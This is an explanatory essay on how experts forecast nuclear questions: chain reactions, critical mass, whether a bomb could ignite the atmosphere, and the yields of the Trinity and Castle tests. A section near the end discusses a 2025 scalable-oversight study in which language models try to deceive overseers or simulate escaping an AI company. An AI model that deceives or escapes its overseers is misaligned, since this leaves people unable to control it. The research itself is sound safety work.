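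Szilard lacked an element that behaved as his idea required. A passage he removed before the final version mentioned uranium and thorium because they are unstable, but he did not foresee that they would split.

It was therefore reasonable to doubt Szilard in 1934. By the end of 1938 he had almost given up himself. After indium, another candidate, failed, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. About a month later he sent a cable telling it to ignore the letter.

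His colleagues' lack of curiosity is harder to defend. Szilard wanted to test the elements one by one, which would have been a modest amount of work, but British physicists showed no enthusiasm. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau also knew what to look for, and said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already firing neutrons at uranium and splitting some of its nuclei, but thought it was making new, heavier elements. Nobody corrected this mistake for more than four years.

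Meanwhile, expert opinion grew more doubtful. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said in 1936 that the more people learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed. As late as January 1939, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards judged in a US government report that atomic energy was possible but "unattainable practically". By the end of that month, several American laboratories had confirmed that uranium splits.

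### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named *fission*. They calculated that each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few for a chemical reaction.

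Some physicists changed their minds within hours. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a colleague a proof that fission was impossible. Within minutes of seeing the signals from fission on a screen, he suggested that it should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools not to recognize fission sooner.

Fission released energy, but a chain reaction also required it to release neutrons. Nobody had yet measured whether it did around 1 February 1939, when Szilard asked Fermi to keep the research secret and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

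*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the danger of dismissing radical technologies, gives a longer version. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he had meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and, when pressed for a number, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The essay merges this conversation with Szilard's idea of 1933, which makes Fermi look more stubborn than he was. It also presents "Nuts!" as Fermi's judgment of the physics, whereas Badash and colleagues report it as his answer to the proposal for secrecy.

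Fermi had grounds for doubt, though the essay asks what physical argument he could have had for a figure as low as ten per cent. A chain reaction required fission to release more than one neutron on average, and enough of these had to hit other uranium nuclei before escaping through the surface or being absorbed by impurities. His estimate may still have been too low, but a single outcome cannot show that.

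Rabi argued that this probability was high enough to act on, given what was at stake. In 1933 he had been among the physicists who told reporters that they agreed with Rutherford. Fermi then helped to find the answer, as a good forecaster should. By April experimenters in Paris and New York had estimated between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, against a true value of about 2.5. Fermi had already agreed in March to delay publication, and in December 1942 he ran the first controlled chain reaction.

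### How much uranium would a bomb need?

A chain reaction did not guarantee a usable bomb. Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically the same as the rest of the uranium, so separating it is very hard. On 16 April he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question because it "would take the entire efforts of a country".

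Bohr was nearly right about the effort required. The United States spent two billion dollars on the project and built industrial plants to separate the isotopes. He wrongly assumed that no country would do it, though a physicist in April 1939 had little basis for predicting how much money and labour a government would commit.

The other unknown was the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Badash and colleagues report several guesses and calculations relevant to the critical mass.

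| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| February 1939 | Oppenheimer | A 10-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might blow up |
| March 1939 | Szilard | A bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, but a boat could carry it |
| April 1939 | Wendell Furry, Harvard | A mass of uranium-235 a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape" |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls | A few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb |

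A sphere of uranium a yard across weighs about 7.6 tonnes, well over a thousand times as much as a few kilograms. Furry did not say that this was the smallest mass that would explode, so the two figures do not directly conflict. But scientists before 1940 did estimate the mass needed in tons, and competent people could differ this much without being careless.

At fixed density, the critical mass varies as the inverse cube of the probability that a neutron causes a reaction in each centimetre of metal. If that probability is half as large, a neutron travels twice as far on average before it causes a reaction. The sphere must then be twice as wide to catch the same share of neutrons, which gives it eight times the volume and therefore eight times the mass.

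| Error in the assumed probability | Resulting error in the critical mass |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | Factor of 8 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 27 |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 1,000 |

Nobody had measured these probabilities well in 1939, because nobody had a usable sample of pure uranium-235. If a physicist's estimate of the probability could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the mass could fall anywhere in a 64-fold range. That could be the difference between a bomb that fits in an aeroplane and one that needs a ship.

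Estimates also differed because they concerned different materials. In June 1939 Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, wrote a paper on the mathematics of critical mass. He published it after some hesitation, having become convinced that ordinary uranium would almost certainly not sustain a chain reaction and that separating enough uranium-235 was improbable. Less than a year later he and Frisch calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of the pure isotope. Separating tons of uranium-235 had seemed hopeless, but separating a few kilograms might be possible during the war.

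British work had nearly stopped. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought that a bomb could not be made. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who usually disagreed with him, had urged his friend Winston Churchill to write to the air minister saying the same. The calculation by Frisch and Peierls revived the British effort and encouraged the American one. In 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists examining the question for the British government, reported that a uranium bomb was practicable. The first test, in July 1945, yielded more than 20 kilotons.

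Frisch and Peierls were also wrong, but in the other direction. They proposed a bomb of a few kilograms and put the critical mass at about 600 grams. The accepted value for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times their figure. Because critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the reaction probability, overestimating that probability by a factor of a little over four is enough to produce this error. The estimate still led to the right decision, because American plants did separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb by 1945. The error may even have helped, since a larger figure would have made separation look more difficult.

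### Failures of nerve and of imagination

In the early 1960s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave two reasons why experts wrongly call things impossible. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the important facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that nobody has yet discovered. Clarke used Rutherford as an example of a failure of imagination.

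That fits Rutherford reasonably well, and Bohr's remark of 1936 even better. Both reasoned from the reactions they knew, which did not include fission, the reaction that later made the bomb possible. But Rutherford's "at present", if he said it, allows for the kind of discovery that Clarke accused him of ignoring.

Failures of nerve are harder to find. Tizard in 1939 is a possible example, since physicists by then knew about fission and the spare neutrons it released. But they still lacked the deciding facts, which were the critical mass and whether anyone could separate the isotopes in quantity. Bohr's doubt was not a failure of nerve either, because within two weeks of telling colleagues that a bomb was impracticable, he insisted at a public meeting in Washington that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could devastate the country for miles around a laboratory.

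Another problem with Clarke's diagnosis is that it covers only people who said "no" and turned out to be wrong. Many people with nerve and imagination were also wrong. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would light bicycle lamps. Others expected radium to power cars. In 1939 a New York Times science writer claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. Someone who dismissed every such claim between 1900 and 1938 would have been right nearly every time.

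The optimists who were right about the outcome were also wrong about how it would come about. Badash and colleagues find that they all counted on improving known processes, and that nobody anticipated a new one like fission. Szilard came closest, because he stated what the missing process would have to do. That gave him an advantage in January 1939 that a general faith in progress would not have.

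### Public statements and private beliefs

If experts had been hiding what they knew, their public forecasts would be poor evidence of what they believed. Some physicists did want secrecy. When John Dunning's group at Columbia University detected fission in January 1939, he wrote in his notebook that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet". Szilard spent that spring asking colleagues in several countries to hold back their papers, but he failed when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway.

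Fermi and many others preferred to play down the chance of a dramatic explosion when they spoke to reporters. But in 1939 the gap between public and private views was fairly small. Physicists argued about a bomb in front of journalists at the Washington meeting, and in June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article predicting "an exceedingly violent explosion" if a large enough mass of uranium reacted. Meanwhile, Bohr, Tizard and Peierls expressed serious doubts in private to colleagues and officials, when they had no need to reassure the public.

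The larger change came after war broke out, when the governments fighting it imposed secrecy. American physicists began to censor themselves effectively in mid-1940, just after Frisch and Peierls had done their calculation. From then on the best-informed people mostly said nothing in public, so their earlier statements went uncorrected. A reader in 1941 could still find Bohr's and Furry's opinions from 1939, but could not have known that a British committee had since concluded that the bomb would work.

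## Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer met with about eight physicists in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and air is mostly nitrogen, so the heat of the bomb might start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

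His colleagues concluded that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Their upper-bound argument has survived every later test and recalculation, and it is the best-known success among forecasts of this kind. People still quote a figure from this episode, "three in a million", as the calculated risk of destroying the world, although there is no sign that anyone calculated it.

### Bethe's answer

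Teller's question grew out of early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. If an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, perhaps it could ignite air too. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe, who would later head the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

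Because nuclei repel each other, two nitrogen nuclei need a collision energy of about 8.5 million electronvolts to touch. In air heated to a million degrees, roughly the temperature Bethe expected next to a bomb, nuclei have an average energy of only about 130 electronvolts. Nuclei with too little energy to overcome the repulsion can occasionally get past it by quantum tunneling, but the chance falls extremely fast as the energy drops.

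Bethe (1946) gave a fuller public account in March, when the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at sea. He compared the air around a bomb with the centres of ordinary stars, which contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees. Even there, protons take several million years to use up the carbon they react with, which is slower than an explosion by a factor of at least 10<sup>14</sup>. Such estimates could be too low if there was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. Bethe assumed the strongest resonance possible, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He expected any future bomb to be safe too, but wanted physicists to repeat the analysis before testing an improved design.

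At the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain it would not. He had worried that the bomb would fail to explode, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The most detailed early calculation is a classified Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, dates it to 14 August 1946, more than a year after the first test, so the report itself cannot have been the basis for going ahead. Bethe remembered that Konopinski's work had settled the question before the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are more cautious, because in 1945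 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Bethe's published argument concerned the temperatures that real bombs produce, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller tried to show that the air would not ignite at any temperature. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates.

The reaction they feared most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 MeV. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus each second is

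½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>), v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the *cross section*, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions, and the half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

Lacking measurements, the three physicists chose assumptions that they thought favoured ignition. They set σ at 2 × 10<sup>-24</sup> square centimetres, roughly the physical size of the nuclei, as if nuclei that touched always fused. In one version they kept this value even at low energies, ignoring the electrical repulsion between nuclei. They also assumed that the energy released would stay where the reaction took place. Because a bomb might raise clouds of steam from the sea, they also checked reactions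 between nitrogen and protons, but found that these reactions could not add much.

The heated air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Wiescher and Langanke contrast this with the inside of a star, where radiation takes a very long time to get out.

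The *safety factor* is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. A value above 1 means the reaction dies out. The factor is very large in relatively cool air, where few nuclei can overcome their repulsion, but it drops quickly as the temperature rises. Just above 10 MeV, or about 120 billion degrees, it is only about 1.6. If nitrogen fused 60% more readily than the report assumed, the energy gained at that temperature would equal the energy lost.

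No bomb comes close to producing such a temperature in a large enough volume of air. The reaction products travel some distance before they give up their energy, so they would escape from a small heated region. LA-602 therefore considers a sphere of air with a radius of nearly 60 metres. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material. That is nearly 30,000 megatons, almost 600 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. LA-602 estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, because burning deuterium radiates away less of its energy.

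In a larger volume, X-rays on their way out also hit hot electrons and take more energy from them, which works against ignition. This effect is related to the one for which Compton had won the Nobel Prize. According to the calculations, this cooling would quench the reaction after it had spread about a hundred metres.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but mentioned a remote chance that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide disaster. It ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking.

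### Better data

In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the results. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the true safety factor was higher.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. At the government's request, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, repeated the calculation on modern computers. The laboratory's director, Batzel, described the results.

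His staff assumed a nitrogen cross section five times the size of the nuclei at high energies, and kept it large at energies where the real reaction almost never happens. They gave every other reaction a cross section 10 to 1,000 times the measured value. They simulated a source that released 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond. The air cooled by radiation, and the reactions stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the source's energy. In a model ocean with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, reactions added 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton source.

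The 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961 did not ignite the atmosphere either. But the measured cross sections are better evidence for the general limit, because they replaced the weakest assumption in the original argument.

### Where "three in a million" came from

The figure of about three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above that. She added that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

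Three in a million was therefore a limit on the risk Compton would accept. Buck gave no calculated value and claimed only that it fell just below the limit. Dudley nevertheless cited the figure in 1975 as a probability. Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and later told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

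Those calculations support Bethe because they compare rates of energy gain and loss, and nothing in LA-602 converts a safety factor into a probability. Compton may well have named a level of risk he would tolerate, perhaps in conversation with Oppenheimer in 1942, but it is very unlikely that anyone calculated a probability just below it. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

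### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability could have had a legitimate meaning in 1942. Compton could not check the physics himself in detail, so he might reasonably have asked how likely it was that Bethe had made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from this question for any calculation of a very small risk. A scientist who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability is

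P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

The first row of the table uses Ord and colleagues' example. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

| Illustrative case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
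| One argument, far smaller calculated risk | 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million that both fail | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| Two arguments with shared assumptions | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 that both fail | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

With one argument, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, and the total is a thousand times the calculated figure, so lowering that figure further makes almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence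 on its own.

Even careful work has a non-negligible chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, which concluded in about 30 steps that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Two researchers found a gap in the reasoning after the accelerator had run for five years, though the corrected risk was still tiny. In nuclear weapons work, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test badly underestimated its yield.

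Retraction rates for medical papers are a poor guide to how often a physics calculation is wrong after several laboratories have repeated it. The chance of disaster if the argument is unsound is even harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. Most mistakes in a safety calculation would not mean that the feared event will happen. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying where the remaining risk lies than for estimating its size.

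Independent checks reduce that risk, as the third row of the table shows. Mangano and a colleague used three in their published analysis of the collider. They argued that black holes would decay at once, that those which did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. Such arguments reduce the risk less if they depend on the same assumption, as in the last row.

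A large margin also helps, because only a very large mistake could then matter. Bethe's comparison with stars leaves a margin of a factor of 10<sup>14</sup>, so an error of a factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion, whereas it would far exceed the margin of 1.6 in LA-602. But a large margin offers little protection if the analysis omits a mechanism, such as the more complicated form of burning that LA-602 left open. Stars provide useful evidence about such omissions because they have kept the same elements hot for billions of years and would have revealed many reactions that theorists had overlooked.

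In the summer of 1942, physicists had one quick estimate and no measurements, so Compton had good reason to want more work. By 1975, theory, measurements, evidence from stars and repeated calculations with exaggerated inputs all indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and Bethe could fairly call ignition impossible.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named a proposed measure of AI risk after Compton. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), defines the *Compton constant* as the probability that people will lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far surpass human abilities. It calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives the story's figure as 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, ten times Buck's.

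Before companies release a highly advanced AI, Tegmark wants them to calculate the probability that it would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. His own calculation gave 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

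The research behind the proposal measures how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven, and fitted lines to the results. For a system 400 points above its overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company and 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

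Such a wide range makes it hard to say which game, if any, resembles real oversight. The researchers acknowledge that their tests are simplified and that they told the models to behave deceptively. They present the work as a first step and hope that more realistic experiments will produce a usable estimate.

They also point out that the risk accumulates if developers repeat the process. If each attempt at oversight has a probability p of permanent failure, and attempts occur at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

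τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With one attempt a year and a 10% chance of failure each time, this half-life is about six and a half years. With a chance of three in a million, it would be about 230,000 years.

The obvious objection is that there is no physics of superintelligence to calculate from. Konopinski and his colleagues could list the likely reactions, write down an energy balance, and exaggerate unmeasured quantities in the direction they knew would make ignition more likely. Nobody has a comparable equation for whether an AI system will deceive its overseers, and there is no natural example to check the answer against, as there was with the stars.

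*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the paper argues that the two cases differ only in degree. It adds that people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

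This is a good reason to make estimates, but it does not make them upper bounds. Suppose a developer's model puts the risk of losing control at 10%, and there is an even chance that the model is unsound. Someone who would put the risk at 1% if the model were unsound should estimate 5.5% overall, while someone who would put it at 90% should estimate 50%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about nine, even though both accept the same calculation.

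## How large nuclear explosions would be

The physicists who ruled out the ignition of the atmosphere were much less sure how large an explosion their bomb would produce. On 10 July 1945, six days before Trinity, the first nuclear test, they thought the most probable yield was 4 kilotons. The best modern estimate of the actual yield is about 25 kilotons.

The designers of hydrogen bombs later both underestimated and overestimated their yields. In March 1954 the American test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times its forecast. Five weeks later another test in the same series yielded only a ninth of its forecast. Physicists at Los Alamos now reject the claim that Bravo's designers overlooked a vital nuclear reaction, though the test became a standard example of experts making that mistake.

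### Guesses before Trinity

*Countdown*, a chapter of a history of the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that the staff planned the Trinity test for yields between 100 and 10,000 tons and prepared safety measures for up to 20,000. Although the planned yields spanned a factor of 100, the explosion was more than twice as large as the highest of them.

The estimates had been cautious from the start, and the staff were not certain that the bomb would explode. Shortly before the test, Hans Bethe reviewed what they knew and did not know about it. The physicist Frederick Reines came away dejected. "It seemed as though we didn't know anything," he recalled.

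Scientists who were not directly involved in the Trinity test set up a betting pool on the yield, and most of them chose low numbers. James Conant, a chemist on the committee that set policy for the project, had settled on 4.4 kilotons but never entered the pool. He watched the explosion and wrote an account the next day, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*. The error ratios below use the modern yield estimate of 24.8 kilotons.

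| Forecast | Kilotons | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, reputedly | 0.2 | 124 |
| Most probable yield, 10 July | 4 | 6.2 |
| Conant | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Isidor Rabi | 18 | 1.4 |
| Edward Teller | About 45 | 0.55 |

Rabi won, but according to *Countdown*, he picked 18,000 tons only because other people had already taken all the low numbers. Teller's guess was too high by a factor of 1.8, still much better than the official estimate. With bets spread from zero to 45,000 tons, somebody was likely to come close, so the pool is weak evidence of who understood the bomb best.

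### Measuring the explosion

The yield was hard to determine even after the bomb had gone off. The flash lasted so long that Conant, stunned, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Within about ten minutes, Oppenheimer announced a yield of 2,100 tons, which the onlookers did not believe. He had converted the first blast measurement incorrectly, and the correct conversion gave 7,000 tons. By noon the best estimate was 10,000 to 15,000 tons.

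According to Hutterer's *Revising Trinity* (2022), the official yield of the Trinity test was 18.6 kilotons in 1945, and the government raised it to 21 in 1963. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) put it at 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, in *A New Yield Assessment for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*. They analysed trinitite, the greenish glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert floor. Splitting plutonium produces short-lived forms of zirconium, which decay into molybdenum, so the glass contains a few hundredths of a percent more of certain kinds of molybdenum than ordinary soil does. The chemists used this excess to calculate how many plutonium atoms had split.

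A conference abstract, *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, gives much lower yields, from 5.8 to 14.9 kilotons. These estimates are weak grounds for rejecting the higher ones, because they come from only four pieces of trinitite and a simple method of analysis, and they vary by a factor of more than 2.5. Even if the yield was only 5.8 kilotons, the forecast of 4 was too low.

The revisions matter more for judging the safety provisions than for judging the forecast. For eighteen years the official yield was 18.6 kilotons, just within the 20 that the staff had allowed for. The revised estimates of 21 and 24.8 kilotons both exceed that limit.

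The staff attached no probabilities to their estimates before the test, so we cannot tell how much the result should have surprised them. A week after the test, Oppenheimer gave probabilities in a letter about the plutonium bomb that the Air Force was about to use in combat. He put the chance of a yield below 5 kilotons at about 6%, and below 1 kiloton at about 2%. Less than two weeks before his letter, 4 kilotons had been considered the most probable yield, but a single successful test made a yield that low seem unlikely.

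### Six shots in the Pacific

The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, took place in the Marshall Islands in November 1952. Its designers expected a yield of 10 megatons and thought 50 was possible but unlikely, according to the official history *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013). The yield was 10.4 megatons. The forecast was therefore off by a ratio of only 1.04, which is remarkable for a type of bomb that nobody had exploded before. But the device weighed 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) and was no use as a weapon.

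Operation Castle, in the spring of 1954, was meant to turn this success into bombs that an aircraft could carry. The forecasts and outcomes in the table come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website. The error ratio for Union uses the midpoint of its forecast range of 3 to 4 megatons. The last column gives the base-ten logarithm of the error ratio, so a perfect forecast scores zero.

| Shot | Forecast (megatons) | Stated range | Outcome | Error ratio | Logarithm |
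|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | 4–8 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Romeo | 4 | 1.5–7 | 11 | 2.75 | 0.44 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.33–2.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.96 |
| Union | 3–4 | 1–6 | 6.9 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Yankee | 9.5 | 7.5–15 | 13.5 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1–2.5 | 1.69 | 0.94 | −0.03 |

Five of these forecasts date from before the series began. The laboratory made the sixth, for Yankee, after seeing Bravo's result, because it replaced the device it had planned to test. Of the five earlier ranges, only Nectar's contained the actual yield.

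The six ratios average about 1.1 on the logarithmic scale, which is misleadingly close to the 1.0 expected of unbiased forecasts because Koon's large shortfall cancels four underestimates. The standard deviation of the six logarithms, a measure of their spread, is 0.52, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3.

A planner who had known this spread in advance could have calculated a range with an 80% chance of containing the yield. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, that range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, or a factor of 4.7 in each direction. For Bravo, this gives 1.3 to 28 megatons, compared with the stated 4 to 8. Six results are too few to measure a spread reliably, and the usual statistical allowance for this raises the factor to about 7, which widens the range for Bravo to between just under 1 megaton and about 41.

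However, the bell curve does not fit these results well. Koon was a fizzle, in which most of the expected reaction never took place, and it alone accounts for about three-quarters of the squared deviations behind the 0.52. A range extending a factor of 2.75 either side of the forecast would have contained the other five outcomes, but including Koon requires a factor of 9. The other five shots averaged 1.8 times their forecasts, with a spread of only about a factor of 1.6 around that average.

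A better forecast would therefore have given the chance that the bomb fails and, separately, the range of yields if it works. Judging by the five successful shots, a working bomb with a forecast of 6 megatons should have had an 80% range of about 6 to 19 megatons. Nobody could have known this range before the series, but the designers could still have separated the two estimates. A single average conceals that a 10% chance of a fizzle does not make a 19-megaton explosion less dangerous to a town near the test site.

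### How the designers revised their forecasts

After Bravo, the designers raised their forecasts for the other devices and widened the ranges, mostly at the upper end.

| Shot | Revised forecast (megatons) | Revised range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo | 8 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 1.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 5–10 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 2–3 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Three of the four revised ranges contained the outcome, as did the range for Yankee. This was a big improvement, and the designers made it faster than the financial officers did after their own misses. Part of it came from using less precise ranges. Union's ran from 1 to 18 megatons, so the outcome was likely to fall inside it. The new central forecasts were much better for Romeo and Union but worse for the other two. Nectar's original forecast had been only about 6% too high, while the midpoint of its revised range was nearly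 50% too high. The designers had apparently concluded that their bombs were more powerful than they had thought, but this was true of only some of the bombs.

These figures also warrant caution because the six tests took place within eleven weeks and Los Alamos designed every device except Koon, so a single mistaken assumption could have affected several forecasts. Six results from one series are more like a case study than a sample of nuclear forecasts. Including Ivy Mike lowers the typical factor of error only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0.

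Cancelled tests may also make the record look better than it should. The Livermore laboratory, which had designed Koon, had a second device ready with a forecast yield of 125 kilotons. Kunkle and Ristvet write that Koon's failure made it evident that this device would not work as intended either, so the test's leaders called it off. The 125-kiloton forecast was probably far too high, but without a test it can't be counted as an error.

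### What had Bravo's designers expected?

Published figures for Bravo's forecast differ. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives 5 to 6 megatons, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 6 to 7. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, write only that the yield was roughly twice what the calculations had suggested, which implies a forecast of about 7.5. The actual yield was therefore between 2 and 3 times the forecast. Which figure is used makes little difference to the spread of the whole series, because Koon accounts for most of it.

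The more important disagreement is about the upper end of the range. The Nuclear Weapon Archive treats 8 megatons as the estimated maximum, which would mean that Bravo's yield was nearly double what its designers thought possible. Kunkle and Ristvet call it a legend that the yield was a complete surprise. At the request of the test's scientific staff, the designers had also calculated an upper limit "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and they radioed it on 18 February, eleven days before the test. Kunkle and Ristvet say both groups thought the yield could be as large as 15 megatons.

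William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, had been even more cautious. In December 1953 he told his staff to base safe distances for aircraft on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. The general policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one.

If this account is right, 4 to 8 megatons was a range of likely yields, and the designers kept a separate figure for the worst case. The best estimate for Bravo was then poor but the safety limit was reasonable, although fallout still reached inhabited islands. The official history cites the messages from 1953 and 1954, which makes it the stronger source on this point. But Ogle chose his limit because he distrusted the calculations, and a less suspicious person in charge might have used 8 megatons as the safety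 limit too.

### The lithium explanation

Most accounts attribute Bravo's unexpectedly large yield to the lithium in its fuel. Natural lithium has two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. According to the usual story, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive repeats, the designers expected lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But when a fast neutron hits lithium-7, it can produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The explosion therefore had far more fuel than the designers had expected.

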